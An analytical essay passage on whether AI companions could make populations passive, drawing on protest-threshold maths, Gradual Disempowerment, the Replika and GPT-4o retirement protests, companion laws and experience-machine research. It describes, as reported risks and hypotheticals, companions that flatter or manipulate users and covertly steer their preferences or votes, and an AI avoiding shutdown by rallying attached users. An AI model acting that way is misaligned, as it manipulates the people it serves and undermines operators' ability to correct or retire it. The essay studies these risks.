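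China's government seems to believe that distraction works. In 2017, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to study officials who posed as ordinary people online. They estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. The officials mostly avoided arguing with critics and posted cheerful or patriotic messages, often in bursts when unrest seemed possible. The study is good evidence of the government's strategy, but weaker evidence that readers lost interest in protesting.

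### How a few absences can stop a protest

Most of the effects in these studies are modest, but small changes can matter a great deal because people often decide whether to protest by seeing how many others have joined. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this by giving each person a threshold, the number of people who must already have joined before she will.

A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before they join. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. If each person independently has a 5% chance of staying at home with a companion, only five are missing on average, but the protest stops growing at the first gap. For example, if the 12 people with lower thresholds have joined but the person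 with threshold 12 is absent, the protest stops at 12 people because the next person needs 13.

At least *k* people therefore join only if the first *k* all turn up, which has a probability of 0.95ᵏ. The average size of the protest is the sum of these probabilities:

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18.9

About 19 people protest, although about 95 were available. All 100 join only about once in 170 attempts.

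This fragility depends on the thresholds being evenly spread, so that each person's arrival is just enough to bring in the next. If the same 100 people have different thresholds and fall into five groups of 20, a few absences hardly matter.

| Thresholds | Who might stay at home | Average number who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99, evenly spread | Nobody | 100 |
| 0 to 99, evenly spread | Anyone, with a 5% chance | 19 |
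| 0 to 99, evenly spread | Only people with thresholds of 50 or more, with a 5% chance | 68 |
| Groups of 20 with thresholds of 0, 10, 30, 50 and 70 | Anyone, with a 5% chance | 95 |

In the last row, the first group brings roughly 19 people, far more than the 10 the second group needs, and each later group also has people to spare. The third row may be more realistic than the second, since committed activists are probably less likely than others to stay at home with a chatbot.

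Nobody knows the thresholds of a real population in advance. This is one reason revolutions such as East Germany's surprise people and surveys of average contentment predict them poorly. People also know mainly what their friends are doing, so someone with fewer friends may never learn that enough others have joined.

A companion's operator might be able to estimate thresholds from what users tell it. In the evenly spread crowd, it would only have to keep the person with threshold 1 at home to leave the first protester alone. But a companion could also persuade someone to go first in a crowd that would otherwise do nothing because nobody has a threshold of 0.

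### Companions that stir people up

Entertained populations have rebelled. In Constantinople in 532, supporters of rival chariot-racing teams joined forces against the emperor Justinian. The races had given them an organisation and a place to meet. They burned much of the city and proclaimed another emperor before Justinian's troops killed thousands of them in the racing stadium.

Private conversations with a companion don't bring people together as spectacles did, so companions might pacify people more effectively. But users find each other online, and Replika's users objected loudly when the company removed erotic role-play, much as the people of Marienberg protested over their satellite dish.

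The other difficulty is that a companion can make people angrier. If it has learned to flatter, like the model Williams and colleagues trained, it may agree with an angry user that her employer is exploiting her, and might strengthen a grievance that a tactful friend would have talked her out of. It could also tell her about her legal rights or help her write a leaflet. China's government has limited companion services, so it presumably doesn't regard them as a dependable way to keep people calm.

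On the other hand, complaining to a companion might replace doing something about the complaint. Talking to a chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness, and being heard might reduce anger too. Television research can't show which effect is stronger, because viewers can't have a conversation with a television. A trial that paid some heavy users to give up their companions could also record whether they voted, attended meetings or joined protests. If they became more active than those who kept theirs, that would support premise 5 much better than the evidence from Italy or Indonesia does.

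### Pacification without a ruler

A population could become passive even if nobody wanted it to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and the state, even if no system tries to seize power.

Their account of culture starts from the idea that beliefs and habits compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, the harm they could do has been limited, because a way of life that ruined its followers eventually had no one left to practice it. If AI systems could create, spread and even consume culture, a harmful idea might survive without healthy human communities.

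Societies took decades to learn about spam and social media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could speed up cultural change so much that people would not have that long to learn about the next danger, which might be a very charming AI companion. In the more extreme scenario, superstimuli far stronger than today's social media would turn people into passive consumers of culture. In a milder one, companions would become people's colleagues, advisers, partners and therapists. Kulveit and colleagues say this would not obviously be bad in itself, but people would have less influence over how their culture changed.

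This argument is about what could happen, and the part about superstimuli is the most speculative. Today's companions are far from irresistible. Guingrich and Graziano found that word games were more habit-forming than Replika. The milder version would require only that people slightly prefer the machine in one role after another, not an irresistible product or the mass pursuit of pleasure that Turchin and Denkenberger describe.

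In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) consider a single helpful assistant. Like Carroll and colleagues, they worry that a system built to do what its user wants can also change what she wants. They add that narrowing her wishes may be an easy way to satisfy them. An assistant that recommends actions could gradually reduce the options she considers until she nearly always chose the same one. She might feel in control throughout, because people are poor judges of how much control they have.

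Mitelut and colleagues simulated truthful assistants that never coerce anyone and found that small random biases could grow as people and assistants interacted. An assistant could drastically change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on them. The researchers suggest strict limits on such influence and a separate goal of preserving people's agency, meaning their power to shape their social, political and economic future. Simulations in simple environments can show that a helpful assistant might reduce agency. They are much weaker evidence that such assistants tend to do so by design, since a real assistant might equally introduce its user to options she had never considered.

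A helpful companion could still weaken collective action by solving problems one at a time. Suppose a tenant asks her companion about a rent increase. It writes a good letter, and the landlord takes £20 off. If companions do the same for all 40 tenants in the building, none of them has much reason to organise with the others. Every companion has done what its user asked, but there is no tenants' association to oppose the landlord when he later decides to sell the building.

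Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they can't understand or affect. The comparison fits people's dependence better than their character. Farmers made cattle docile by selective breeding over many generations. An AI companion can change habits and expectations, which people may later unlearn, although children who grew up with companions might find them hard to question. Farmers also look after cattle because they need milk and meat. If nobody needed people's work, people would be more like carthorses after tractors replaced them.

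### Why resistance might stop working

People's power to resist depends on what others lose without their cooperation. States have needed their people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped produce public education and political rights, and that it constrains even dictators.

AI could weaken strikes by making governments less dependent on human work for revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from human work. If half of all workers strike, it loses 40% of its revenue until they return. If AI systems took over most production and human work supplied only 5% of revenue, the same strike would cost the government 2.5% of its revenue, and it could wait out strikers who were just as determined.

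Soldiers and police also have leverage because they can refuse orders. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched, and the armed forces in the city did not fire on them. A ruler with automated weapons might not need soldiers and police to obey, and AI surveillance could help him stop a protest before it started. High turnout would then do little to ensure that a protest succeeded.

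Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as a partial precedent for what could happen when AI replaces people's work. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil income, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Such institutions might also protect people when AI replaces their work, if they are in place early enough.

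Pacification would therefore do the most harm while people still had leverage. A ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have little to fear from resistance, and less reason to pay for comforts that prevented it. Some comforts might be cheap enough to remain available anyway. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which people struggle to afford basic necessities but can still enter engaging virtual worlds full of AI characters.

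## Whether users, companies and laws would correct the problem

Even if companions did pacify people, they would probably take years to do it, and somebody might intervene first. The argument's sixth premise is that users, companies and laws do not correct the problem in time.

### Leaving or complaining

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Zhang and colleagues found that many companion users leave within a year, and people in the farewell experiments were more inclined to quit an app that pleaded with them.

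Users with a long history in one app find it harder to leave. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) examined 866 entries about lost continuity from Replika's Reddit forum, in which the word "reset" appeared 315 times. After an update in December 2020 wiped the companions' history with their users, people reacted with grief rather than annoyance. Anyone who moves to a rival app loses that history too. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, reports that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their character on another service, while others mourned it as they would a death.

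### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could get sexual content from the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without warning. Roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions, which now responded to flirting with "let's change the subject".

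De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the change, posts rose from about 93 a day to about 374. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Replika's parent company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions, including erotic role-play.

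These figures don't describe Replika's users in general, because people who post in fan forums are unusually devoted and software judged the mood of each post. Some users had also wanted less sexual behaviour from Replika. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes frequent complaints about uninvited advances, including towards people who had said they were minors, and about seductive messages that seemed designed to sell the premium plan. The company gave in to users who missed the feature, but restored it only for existing users.

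### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work, for example as a partner in a creative business. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. The posts are consistent with that explanation, but they came from only 381 accounts, and analyzing their wording can't establish why people protested.

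On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that earlier complaints had led it to give newer models more personality and adjustable warmth. The 0.1% understates demand, since only paying customers could still select GPT-4o. Protest peaked around the retirement, but OpenAI went ahead.

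*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is the largest study of the campaign and covers both episodes. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model. Among posts clear enough to classify, 10.9% were mainly about collective action, such as petitions, and 2.3% were about alternatives to GPT-4o. The difference is weak evidence that users preferred protesting to leaving, because people who had happily switched to another chatbot had little reason to post under #keep4o.

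### What the protests mean for the argument

The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o circulated petitions, recruited others and argued about their rights, and their first campaign succeeded within days. This counts against the idea that attached users stop caring about anything outside the conversation. It is much weaker evidence about whether they stay engaged in politics generally, because these users were fighting to keep their companion.

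The campaign strengthens the worry about control, because the campaigners were resisting a change that OpenAI regarded partly as a correction. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself.

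A firm could deliberately exploit users' attachment to their companions. In 2023 Replika's users were unsure why their companions had changed. A company in the same position could tell its users that a regulator was taking their companions away, and give them the regulator's address. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off could appeal to the same users. There is no evidence that a company or an AI system did this with Replika or GPT-4o, and the users may simply have been right that the replacement was worse for them.

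The campaign was also small. If ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, the 6,270 accounts were about one in 110,000 of them. OpenAI eventually retired the old model after giving two weeks' notice, offering warmer models and waiting until few people used it. An operator could follow the same steps to replace a harmless companion with one that steered its users, and those who preferred the harmless one would have no more power to keep it than ChatGPT's users had.

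### What companies do

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures on the company's attempt to reduce dependence and describes its work with more than 170 clinicians. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions and moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI also trains it to encourage human contact. In one example, a user says he prefers talking to AI, and the model replies that it wants to add to the good things people give him, not replace them.

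OpenAI estimates that the update cut replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that compliance on a set of deliberately difficult conversations rose from 50.7% to 97.6% between the August and October versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found a smaller reduction, with 42% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they rated.

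All these figures measure what the model writes, not whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends. A user can read a message about the value of friendship and keep chatting with the model. Dependence also builds over many conversations. OpenAI has since added a safeguard for risks that become clear only over time, but it covers self-harm and harm to others.

Age limits are the other main measure. OpenAI has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. Such limits may protect children well, but they leave out nearly everyone who can vote or strike.

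Commercial pressure has also pushed the other way. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised fewer "preachy" responses and said it was working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. Users could already choose a friendly style and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a moderately warm model produced the most attachment. A company might be able to make a model friendly without making people rely on it, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether OpenAI has done so.

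### What the laws require

| Rule | Main requirements | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | A protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm; reminders that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | A similar protocol; a notice that the chatbot is artificial if users might think otherwise; annual reports from July 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
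| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Age checks, limits on children's use, risk assessments and independent audits | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| China's interim measures | An easy way to exit; limits on content for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A ban on manipulative AI that causes significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| US GUARD Act | A ban on AI companions for minors | Bill introduced in the Senate in October 2025 |

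California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. That could include ChatGPT, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts uncertainty about whether general-purpose products are covered. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

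Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes a stricter draft of the California law from July 2025. The clause that dealt most directly with training for engagement would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. The draft would also have required outside audits and regular reminders for users of all ages. None of these provisions is in the enacted text. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, but that may not be why California dropped the provisions.

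SB 1119 brought back audits, but for child safety. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. By default, a child's companion can't keep memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16. It also can't send push notifications, and the child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A company that doesn't want to check ages must apply the protections to everyone.

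The daily limit would affect many children if their use is similar to the Character.AI average, which the Assembly committee put at about two hours a day. In Oberman's model, switching off memory would also weaken the incentive to build reliance. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI may have thought the rules were right, or it may have preferred rules that also bound its competitors.

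In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with AI companions and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry collects information but does not itself restrict the companies.

### Do reminders help?

New York and California both rely on reminders that a companion is not human, on the theory that people will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot can't feel anything for them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments while knowing that the companion was a machine.

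A reminder that the companion isn't a person might even strengthen the bond. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. An isolated user could feel more alone when told that her only source of support isn't a person. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to join the companion in its own reality. They cite the final message of a young person who expressed that wish before dying by suicide.

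One death can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, and the paper reports no trial of reminders. The evidence that reminders work is equally weak. According to Michigan State University (2026), the researchers want studies of both the wording of reminders and their effect on dependence. Such studies should test the reminder that a companion is artificial separately from the prompt to take a break, since the prompt gives a user something to do.

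Most adults would hardly ever see New York's three-hourly reminder. The users in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged under an hour a day, so they would normally see only the notice at the start. A more useful notice might tell people something they are less likely to know, such as whether the company trains the companion to keep them talking. The persuasion research also supported warnings more than labels.

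### Why an authoritarian state would restrict companions

Five Chinese government bodies jointly issued rules for AI services that offer the public sustained, human-like emotional interaction. If companions pacified people, the government might be expected to hand them out instead. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the December 2025 draft as an attempt to deal with "AI companion addiction". The final version requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

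The simplest explanation is that officials think companions can hurt people. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* lists concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among minors and older adults. An authoritarian government can want healthy children for the same reasons as any other government. It also wants workers, and China's government wants more marriages and births. A population absorbed in artificial partners would provide fewer of all three.

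Another explanation is that the government restricts companions because it fears that those it doesn't control might stir people up or help them to organise. A chatbot holds millions of private conversations, any of which could turn to politics. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that the draft rules banned content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities. In Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), the internet regulator gives national security as one aim of the final rules, alongside citizens' rights.

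The government could also be keeping the option of using companions itself. Making providers answer to the state would be a sensible first step towards controlling what companions say. But a ruler who was counting on addiction would be unlikely to require an easy exit, so the rules are some evidence that Beijing doesn't currently see dependence on companions as useful. A milder plan is still possible, in which people get some comfort from an approved companion but keep going to work. The instructions that approved companions receive about political topics would be better evidence of the government's intentions than the published rules.

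### Which rules would reach a firm or a ruler

Most of these laws protect individuals, mainly children, from suicide, sexual content and overuse. A company could follow New York's law and still have its companion praise one political party to every adult user. Age checks, crisis protocols and reminders would not prevent this.

California also has an older law against using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them about its artificial identity. It wouldn't stop a companion from influencing votes, because the operator escapes liability by disclosing that the companion is a bot. Users already know they are talking to a bot, and the persuasion experiments give little reason to think that knowing this protects them.

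Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule against steering. It bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

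A companion that invented a scandal the night before an election might well break this rule. Gradual steering would be much harder to prosecute. If a companion changed a user's vote through a year of friendly remarks, each with little effect alone, a regulator would have to show that she would otherwise have voted differently and that the change had harmed her significantly. Staying at home instead of going to a union meeting would be even harder to classify as a manipulated decision. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that wanted to control its citizens would probably claim that exemption.

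Rules on design could catch more, because they don't require proof of harm to a particular person. The clause California dropped was one such rule, and China's draft contained another, which barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Regulators could also extend the audits in SB 1119 to adults and require auditors to check whether a companion treats political subjects differently for different users. Letting people take their conversation history to a rival would make switching easier, although it wouldn't reproduce the manner of a model like GPT-4o.

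None of this binds a ruler who writes the rules and appoints the auditors. China's measures give the state more power over companies but give citizens little power over the state. Protection against such a ruler would have to come from courts, elections and a press that he doesn't control, and those are much easier to defend before he controls the companions as well.

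## Would a contented population have lost anything?

Suppose a 78-year-old widower has outlived most of his friends, and his children live abroad. For two years he goes to a weekly lunch club but gets to know nobody, and he spends his evenings alone. Then he starts talking to an AI companion. He becomes cheerful, looks forward to the evenings and stops going to the lunch club, because he no longer wants company. He knows that the companion is software.

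He does better than the average user in any of the trials of AI companions, so he is a hard case for the argument's seventh premise, that the outcome would be bad even if the people were content. If he has lost nothing, a nation of people like him may have lost nothing either.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, thinking and feeling that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because we want to be kind or generous, not merely to feel as if we were. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide" (New Statesman, 2025).

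He ruled out some easy reasons for refusing. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. In a version from 1989, trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and users forget that they ever plugged in. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. If only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it, a very pleasant life in the machine is better for her than an ordinary life outside.
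2. Even when told to ignore their duties to others, most people would refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation is that they care about reality for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for so many people caring about reality is that contact with it really is good for them.
5. Therefore pleasure and pain are not the only things that make a life good or bad for the person living it.

The fourth step is necessary because many people valuing something doesn't prove that it is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily wrong.

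The experience machine argument is against hedonism about well-being and any other theory on which only a person's experiences can make her life go better or worse. It doesn't challenge the claim that pleasure is very good, or refute utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible for everyone. They would usually tell you to stay out of the machine, because you could create more happiness by persuading two other people to go in.

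### What people choose

Felipe de Brigard (2010) reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or go back to their real lives. He told some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He told a third group nothing about their real lives.

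If people care mainly about reality, most should leave. Many stayed, which De Brigard attributes to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The same bias could explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine. In that case step 3 fails, and their refusal is no evidence that they value reality.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, looked for a version of the thought experiment with no status quo to protect. His participants advised a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reused Boris but made the two lives equally pleasant. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure without changing what people perceive. In Weijers's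 2018 conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, some participants also learned that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine, in a shorter version | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
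| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for an unknown life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | For Boris: a more pleasant machine, or reality | 55% |
| Rowland | For Boris: an equally pleasant machine, or reality | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter a machine | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter a machine, with family and friends already in theirs | 68% |

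The Chronicle of Higher Education reports all three results of De Brigard's experiment, though some summaries give only the prison one. The most interesting result is from the version in which students didn't know what their real life was like. They had no reason to expect more pleasure outside, and a dislike of change should have made them stay, yet 54% chose to leave. Something attracted them to reality, although it may just have been curiosity. Each version had only 24 students, so 54% is 13 people.

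The slides also break down the roughly 40-point difference between Nozick's machine and Boris's choice. Making the status quo neutral accounted for 12 points, asking about a stranger for another 12, and removing irrelevant details for 16. A large effect therefore remains after accounting for status quo bias, but some of it comes from the strangeness of Nozick's story.

In Rowland's study, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Boris had to give up nothing for it, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it too. The result supports Nozick in that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Rowland's reading of De Brigard's figures is more informative. Far more people would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison, as we would expect if they value reality but value pleasure more.

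Part of Nozick's conclusion still holds. Many people seem to think reality is worth something, but would give it up for enough pleasure. This is awkward for strict hedonists, who think reality is worth nothing in itself. But premise 7 requires that the loss outweigh the contentment, and these experiments don't show that it does.

The widower lives in the real world and has real conversations with software, so the pill is a closer comparison than Nozick's machine, and about half of participants would take it. The pill raises a different question, whether a person's feelings should fit his situation. It is hard to see how feeling lonely would be better for a man with no friends unless it led him to do something about it, though someone might think he ought to feel that way. The participants in the 2018 study who had lost everyone were the most willing to plug into the machine.

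Inglis (2021) came closest to testing premise 7. She asked participants at a Chinese university about a world where every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that asking about everyone may prompt moral judgements instead of judgements about well-being, and that participants may have pictured something boring or disgusting. Most defenders of engineered happiness would also reject that future.

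### The case for engineered happiness

Hedonists can use status quo bias against their critics. David Pearce, a British philosopher who has argued since 1995 for abolishing all suffering, asks people to imagine meeting an alien civilisation whose members enjoy lifelong bliss. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he doubts that more than a tiny fraction of us would urge the aliens to bring suffering back. If he is right, our reluctance to give up suffering may be mostly status quo bias.

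Pearce proposes gradients of bliss rather than an electrode for everyone. People's moods would still rise and fall with events, but over a much higher range. On a scale where today's moods run from −10 to +10, he imagines genetic engineering that would make them run from +70 to +100. Bad news would still feel worse than good news, so people could learn from it, and they would keep their relationships and their contact with the world. This avoids most of Nozick's objection, but it is a long way off. In Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016), Pearce concedes that no licensed antidepressant reliably produces permanent bliss of any kind.

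Would such people still resist a tyrant? Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone chooses whatever gives them the most pleasure on average, and that engineers replace each old mood *u* using the rule

new mood = 85 + 1.5*u*

which turns −10 into 70 and +10 into 100. Whichever option came out ahead before still comes out ahead, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the order. A woman who would have risked her job to join a strike would still join it.

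The exception is a risk of death. Suppose life under the tyrant is worth +2 to her, freedom is worth +6, and death stays at 0 because she would feel nothing. Before the change, she would join an uprising that was sure to free her if she survived, as long as its chance of killing her was below 67%. Afterwards, life under the tyrant is worth +88 and freedom +94, so she would join only if the chance was below about 6%, because she has more to lose. Even perfectly designed bliss could protect a ruler who was willing to kill. Real people don't calculate like this, though, and many who risk their lives for a cause do it for others.

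Pearce expects happy people to be harder to control. In BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he accepts that soma pacifies the citizens of *Brave New World*, but argues that raising everyone's mood and motivation would be "subversive of authority". He regards depression as partly a form of submission, and thinks that people in excellent mental health won't let others boss them around. In *Totalitarian*, a chapter of his essay on Huxley's novel, he adds that rats and monkeys on a common type of antidepressant rise in rank or stop caring about it. He admits that this evidence isn't decisive. It also concerns confidence, and a confident person still needs a grievance before she rebels. East Germans who watched Western television seem to have grown more tolerant of the regime because their evenings were more fun, which has little to do with submissiveness.

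In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) tries to remove the defects of wireheading. He distinguishes fast euphoria, the energy of stimulants or anticipation, from slow euphoria, the calm of opioids or a hug, and from spiritual euphoria, which changes how someone sees the big picture. Each can go wrong by itself. Drugs stop working and cause withdrawal, and too much fast euphoria can make a person forget that she has a future. He would rewire the brain so that each kind temporarily weakens itself and makes another kind easier to reach. His invented couple, Leona and Link, keep learning and never get stuck as they go from waking up eager to work, to wildly creative states in the afternoon, to bliss at night.

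In theory, this cycle of euphorias answers the complaint that permanent bliss must be idle or monotonous, but it is less reassuring about politics. Gómez-Emilsson wants his wireheads to have an accurate picture of the world and protection against mind control, and the cycle provides neither. If the police arrest Leona's neighbour at noon, she may know about it, but she will still feel wonderful that afternoon. Pearce's gradients would at least make the arrest feel bad by comparison, so a ruler would have more to fear from people who had them.

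### Did the widower choose to stop wanting company?

A hedonist can be pleased for the widower and still have reason to worry about him. He says he no longer wants company, but he stopped wanting it after two years of failing to find any. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such cases to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Such preferences are called adaptive because people form them by adjusting to limited options, so satisfying them may not show that a person is well off.

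Elster thought that such preferences undermine autonomy. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) agrees but gives a different reason, which is covert influence. The preference has a cause that the person is necessarily unaware of, so he hasn't decided on it for himself. If the widower weighed up the lunch club and found it noisy and dull, his preference is his own. It isn't his own if he told himself that he had never much liked people, because that hurt less than being ignored, or if the companion responded a little less warmly whenever he mentioned the club and he never noticed.

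The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Adaptive Preferences*, Sen argued that deprived people often stop wanting what others deny them, so someone also has to assess their capability, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. In the widower's case, this means asking whether he could have company if he wanted it, including whether anyone still rings him and whether he can still enjoy talking to someone who interrupts.

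The question of loss matters even if only pleasure counts. Suppose a man's happiness was 3 out of 10 when he was alone, is 6 with an AI companion and would be 8 with two good friends. He has gained 3 points and is missing 2, but he can feel only the gain. Asking him whether he is happy won't reveal the missing 2.

But people often adapt well. Someone who goes blind may build a good life by coming to want different things, and it would be insulting to tell her that her contentment doesn't count. The preference for human company may itself have been an adjustment to limited options, since in 1990 nobody had an alternative.

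### Who controls the supply

The widower's happiness now depends on a company. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, say that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life as he pleases, even if he never does. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may be comfortable for years, but only while the master stays kind.

A hedonist should care whether a companion will last, because future pleasure counts too. If there is a 5% chance each year that the company closes the service, changes the companion's personality or charges more than the user can afford, the chance that the user still has the same companion after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Overnight, Replika's users lost part of what they valued, and OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before it finally retired GPT-4o.

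Human relationships can end suddenly too. His wife could have left him, but she needed him about as much as he needed her, which gave each of them some power over the other. The company has millions of customers and wouldn't notice if he cancelled.

When a whole population depends on something in this way, its supplier gains political power. In a scene from *Brave New World* that Pearce describes to Raal, workers riot when they lose their soma, then hug each other once they have been sprayed with it. Whoever controls the soma can end the riot without giving the workers anything else.

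Contentment doesn't have to come with domination. Someone who ran an AI companion on their own computer wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. Pearce's preferred method, genetic engineering, has a similar advantage, because nobody can withdraw a gene as they could withdraw a drug. But somebody would still decide who got the gene. In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, McCormick replies to Pearce that in practice genetic engineering goes to those who can afford it. A small class of people who were happier, healthier and more confident than everyone else might be very hard to remove from power.

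### Noticing mistakes

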